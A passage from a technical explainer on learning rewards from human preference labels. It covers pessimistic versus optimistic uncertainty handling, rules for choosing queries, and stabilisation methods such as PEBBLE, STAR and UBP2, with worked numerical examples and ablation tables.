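$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\phi_{\pi^*}-v)\big\|$$

for a suitable $\lambda$, where $C$ depends on the range of the rewards. The reasoning uses the earlier split of the loss into two parts, underrating the best policy and overrating the chosen one. If the confidence set contains the true weights, no policy's lowest plausible value exceeds its true value, so the method cannot overrate the chosen policy. It can underrate the best policy by at most twice that policy's penalty.

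The labels need to cover the best behaviour, because otherwise the last factor is large and the guarantee is weak, but they don't need to cover every bad behaviour that might score too high. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

Computing the lowest value over a confidence set is impractical for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest using existing algorithms for learning from fixed data instead. They also regard the term that kept InstructGPT's policy close to its original model as a form of pessimism, though it is imperfect because a pretrained model can produce many answers that no label covers.

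### Opposite choices from the same labels

The four-action example in which the highest-scoring action failed also shows how a bonus and a penalty differ. Suppose there are 1,000 labels, of which 999 compare A with B and one compares B with C. The trainer happened to prefer B in that one comparison, although C is better. If a limit on the weights keeps the fitted first weight at 1, and the radius is $\sqrt{d/n}=\sqrt{2/1000}$, the scores are:

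| Action | True reward | Fitted score | Uncertainty | With bonus | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 | 1.1 | 1.41 | **2.51** | −0.31 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 1.41 | 2.41 | −0.41 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.14 | **0.06** |

The policy chooses A with the bonus and D, the best action, with the penalty. If the data are fixed, the penalty is better, because a policy that chose A would lose 1.0 every time and no later label would correct it.

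Choosing A is useful if the trainer can still answer queries. A and D differ only in the first feature, which the labels barely measure, so comparing them provides the missing information. Any loss from choosing A can be brief. If the trainer had preferred C in the single comparison, the fitted first weight would be −1, and A would still score highest with the bonus, at 0.51. A second answer in favour of C would reduce A's score to 0.10, and the policy would switch to D.

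A penalty can do harm when labels are still available. If the true first weight were 1 instead of −1, A would be worth 1.1, but the penalty would still lead the policy to choose D, worth only 0.1. The policy would never produce A, so the trainer might never get to compare it. With a physical robot, the risk of damage may justify staying near familiar behaviour even while labels are arriving. Proximal Policy Exploration compromises by exploring thinly covered behaviour only near the current policy.

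This argument is a reason to change from a bonus to a penalty when the label budget runs out, because the data are fixed from then on. RUNE and UBP2 only remove the bonus, so their final policies can still favour behaviour that the reward model scores too highly.

### Two rules that disagree

Uncertainty can also guide the choice of queries, through rules such as disagreement and information gain, both of which Zhou and Biyik tested. For an ensemble, disagreement is usually measured as the variance of the members' predicted probabilities.

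The rules can favour different queries. Suppose the three members of an ensemble are equally plausible and make these predictions about two pairs of clips:

| | Query 1 | Query 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the trainer prefers the first clip | 25%, 50%, 75% | 60%, 99%, 99% |
| Variance of the predictions | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 1.00 bits | 0.58 bits |
| Information gain | 0.13 bits | 0.21 bits |

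Disagreement selects query 1 and information gain selects query 2. No answer to query 1 raises any member's probability above one half. If the trainer prefers the second clip in query 2, the probability of the member that predicted 60% rises from one third to 95%, because the other two members gave this answer a probability close to zero.

That advantage depends on the 99% predictions being trustworthy. If the trainer reverses one answer in ten, the gains fall to 0.08 and 0.09 bits, which are nearly equal. An early reward model can also predict 99% just because it was trained for a long time, which would make Query 2 seem more informative than it is.

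### When chosen queries beat random ones

Lee and colleagues compared several rules for choosing pairs on the four-legged Quadruped. Each rule selected pairs from a large random batch. Selecting by disagreement or by entropy, which picks pairs predicted to be closest to 50%, gave higher returns than random selection. A coverage rule, which picks pairs as different from each other as possible, did not, and it took longer to compute. Adding coverage to either disagreement or entropy made the results worse.

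The uncertainty rules performed best even though they selected more pairs that the teacher declared ties. A tie is still informative because it indicates that the two clips should have similar scores.

The benefit doesn't extend to every task or model. When Nabail and colleagues tried entropy in UBP2, success on a door-opening task averaged 0.1%. Zhou and Biyik's results were also mixed, and no rule helped with their crowdsourced labels.

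One likely cause is a poor estimate of uncertainty, as with the ensemble that agreed on the wrong ranking. Another is that an uncertain pair may be irrelevant to the policy. An ensemble can disagree strongly about two unusual ways of falling, but ranking them correctly does not help Walker learn to walk. UBP2's rule therefore favours pairs with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty. Random selection does not depend on the model's errors, so it is sensible for at least part of a small label budget.

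#### Easy and hard instances

Zhu and colleagues point out that their uncertainty measure could also be used to choose queries, by picking the pair whose reward gap has the widest confidence interval. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the interval's position matters too. With an estimated gap of 3 ± 2, the better option is already clear, whereas with 0.2 ± 0.5 the order is still unknown even though the interval is narrower.

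Their greedy rule selects the pair with the largest

$$D(x)-|\hat\theta\cdot x|$$

where $D(x)$ is half the width of the interval. The two pairs above get −1 and 0.3, so the rule selects the second.

In their example, each of $d$ pairs depends on a different feature. All but one have a true gap of 1, and the last has a small gap $\varepsilon$. A rule that chooses queries only by width measures every gap equally precisely, so it needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels to order all the pairs correctly. The greedy rule needs about $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. For 30 pairs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the width rule needs about 3,000 labels and the greedy rule about 130, ignoring constants and logarithms.

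A second, more complicated algorithm comes with an *instance-dependent* guarantee, one that promises fewer labels when the particular set of pairs is easier. The main term in its bound is

$$\rho^*=\min_{\text{query frequencies}}\;\max_x\;\frac{\text{variance of the estimated gap for }x}{(\text{true gap for }x)^2}$$

where the variance is for one label's worth of data. If the reward gaps are bounded, Zhao and Jun show that this term is within a constant factor of a lower bound for any method that reliably orders every pair.

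The guarantee is of little use with a small label budget. Before the algorithm adapts to the answers, it requires a warm-up, which by the formula takes more than 14 million labels for 30 features, 30 pairs and a 5% chance of failure. The simpler greedy rule needs no warm-up. Zhao and Jun report that their algorithms use labels more efficiently than existing methods on real and synthetic preferences.

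Ordering every pair correctly is also a different goal from training a good policy. In the example, about 100 of the 130 labels go to the pair with a gap of 0.1. Getting that pair wrong would lower the policy's reward by only 0.1, compared with 1 for any other pair.

#### Queries from a fixed set of recordings

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, choose queries by how much they could change the estimated value of a policy. The robot's recordings are fixed, but the trainer can still answer questions about them. The method has two phases:

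1. The program trains several reward models on bootstrapped labels and a value function for each. It asks about the two recordings $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ for which two value functions $V_i$ and $V_j$ differ most in

$$\Big|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\Big|$$

2. After the last label, it trains the policy with a smaller discount factor wherever the value estimates vary most.

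The formula ignores differences that cannot affect a choice. If one value function scores the recordings 10 and 4 and another scores them 13 and 7, the result is zero, because both score the first recording 6 higher than the second. If the second function scores them 4 and 10 instead, the result is 12.

The smaller discount factor reduces the influence of uncertain future rewards, so it acts as a penalty. This works because the method assumes rewards between 0 and 1. With negative rewards, a smaller discount factor would raise the estimated value instead.

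OPRIDE therefore explores while labels are available and is pessimistic afterward, which is the approach the four-action example supports. Yang and colleagues report strong results on robot-arm tasks with as few as ten queries. Ten labels carry at most ten bits, enough to distinguish about 1,000 possibilities, so most of what the policy learns must come from the recordings.

For language models, Asghari and colleagues report a tenfold reduction in labels, which reflects the combined effect of choosing queries and collecting labels online.

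### Steadying the training loop

A policy can also fail because its training data or reward keeps changing. PEBBLE addresses two forms of this instability without extra labels.

Exploring before the first query gives the trainer more varied clips to judge. For each state $s$, the program finds the $k$-th nearest stored state, $s^k$, and gives a reward of $\log\lVert s-s^k\rVert$, so the reward is highest for states far from those seen so far.

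The other measure, rescoring stored experience after each refit, keeps the reward consistent. On the *B-Pref* schedule, the robot has stored about 200,000 steps by the tenth refit. Without rescoring, the policy would be trained on several different rewards at once, the oldest from a model fitted to 100 labels. Methods based on PPO, a common training algorithm, avoid the problem by discarding old experience, but the robot then needs more practice.

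Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE did better on most tasks than PrefPPO, their updated version of the 2017 method, with especially large gains on robot arms. They gave both methods the same exploratory pre-training, so that cannot explain the difference. The difference probably comes from reusing old experience, which rescoring makes safe, but the comparison does not measure the effect of rescoring by itself.

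STAR limits how far scores grow by lowering the target probability for the winner, a technique called *label smoothing*. Lee and colleagues tried it with a target of 0.95, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.9. On Walker, with 500 labels and one answer in ten reversed, it helped only marginally. A smaller target gap limits overconfidence, but a wrong label still pushes the score in the wrong direction.

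Overestimated action values also cause instability, which STAR counters with a conservative second Q-network. Smoothing has given weak results elsewhere, so most of STAR's large gain over PEBBLE probably comes from this conservative estimate.

### Using several measures together

RUNE and STAR both build on PEBBLE, so they improve on a method that already uses exploratory pre-training and rescoring. In *UBP2*, Nabail and colleagues ran the most detailed test of a combination, removing one component at a time, with five runs per task.

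| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| All components | 76.1% |
| Without the reward bonus | 75.5% |
| Without the value bonus | 74.3% |
| Without the dynamics bonus | 69.8% |
| Without the query rule | 69.3% |
| Without all four | 62.6% |

Removing the four components one at a time gives losses that add up to 15.5 percentage points, and removing them all together gives a loss of 13.5, so the gains are roughly additive. The dynamics bonus and the query rule account for most of the improvement, while the reward bonus adds only 0.6 points.

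Other combinations in the same experiment give further reason to doubt the reward bonus. Adding it to the query rule and the dynamics bonus raised success from 70.8% to 74.3%, but adding it to the query rule and the value bonus lowered success from 72.5% to 69.8%. Results on single tasks varied too much between runs to interpret these differences with confidence, but the other two bonuses improved the average in every combination tested.

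Uncertainty about the reward may therefore be more useful for choosing queries than for steering the robot. A query about an uncertain clip produces a label directly, while a bonus for uncertainty only produces more uncertain clips, many of which the trainer has no time to label. On the *B-Pref* schedule for Walker, 100 queries cover at most 10,000 of the 20,000 steps in each round.

Combining RUNE with STAR would be harder. RUNE rewards the policy for behaviour whose reward is uncertain, while STAR penalises it for leaving familiar actions, so the two would partly cancel out if used at the same time. Using RUNE while labels are arriving and STAR's conservative estimate afterwards would avoid the conflict, but neither method's experiments include this switch.
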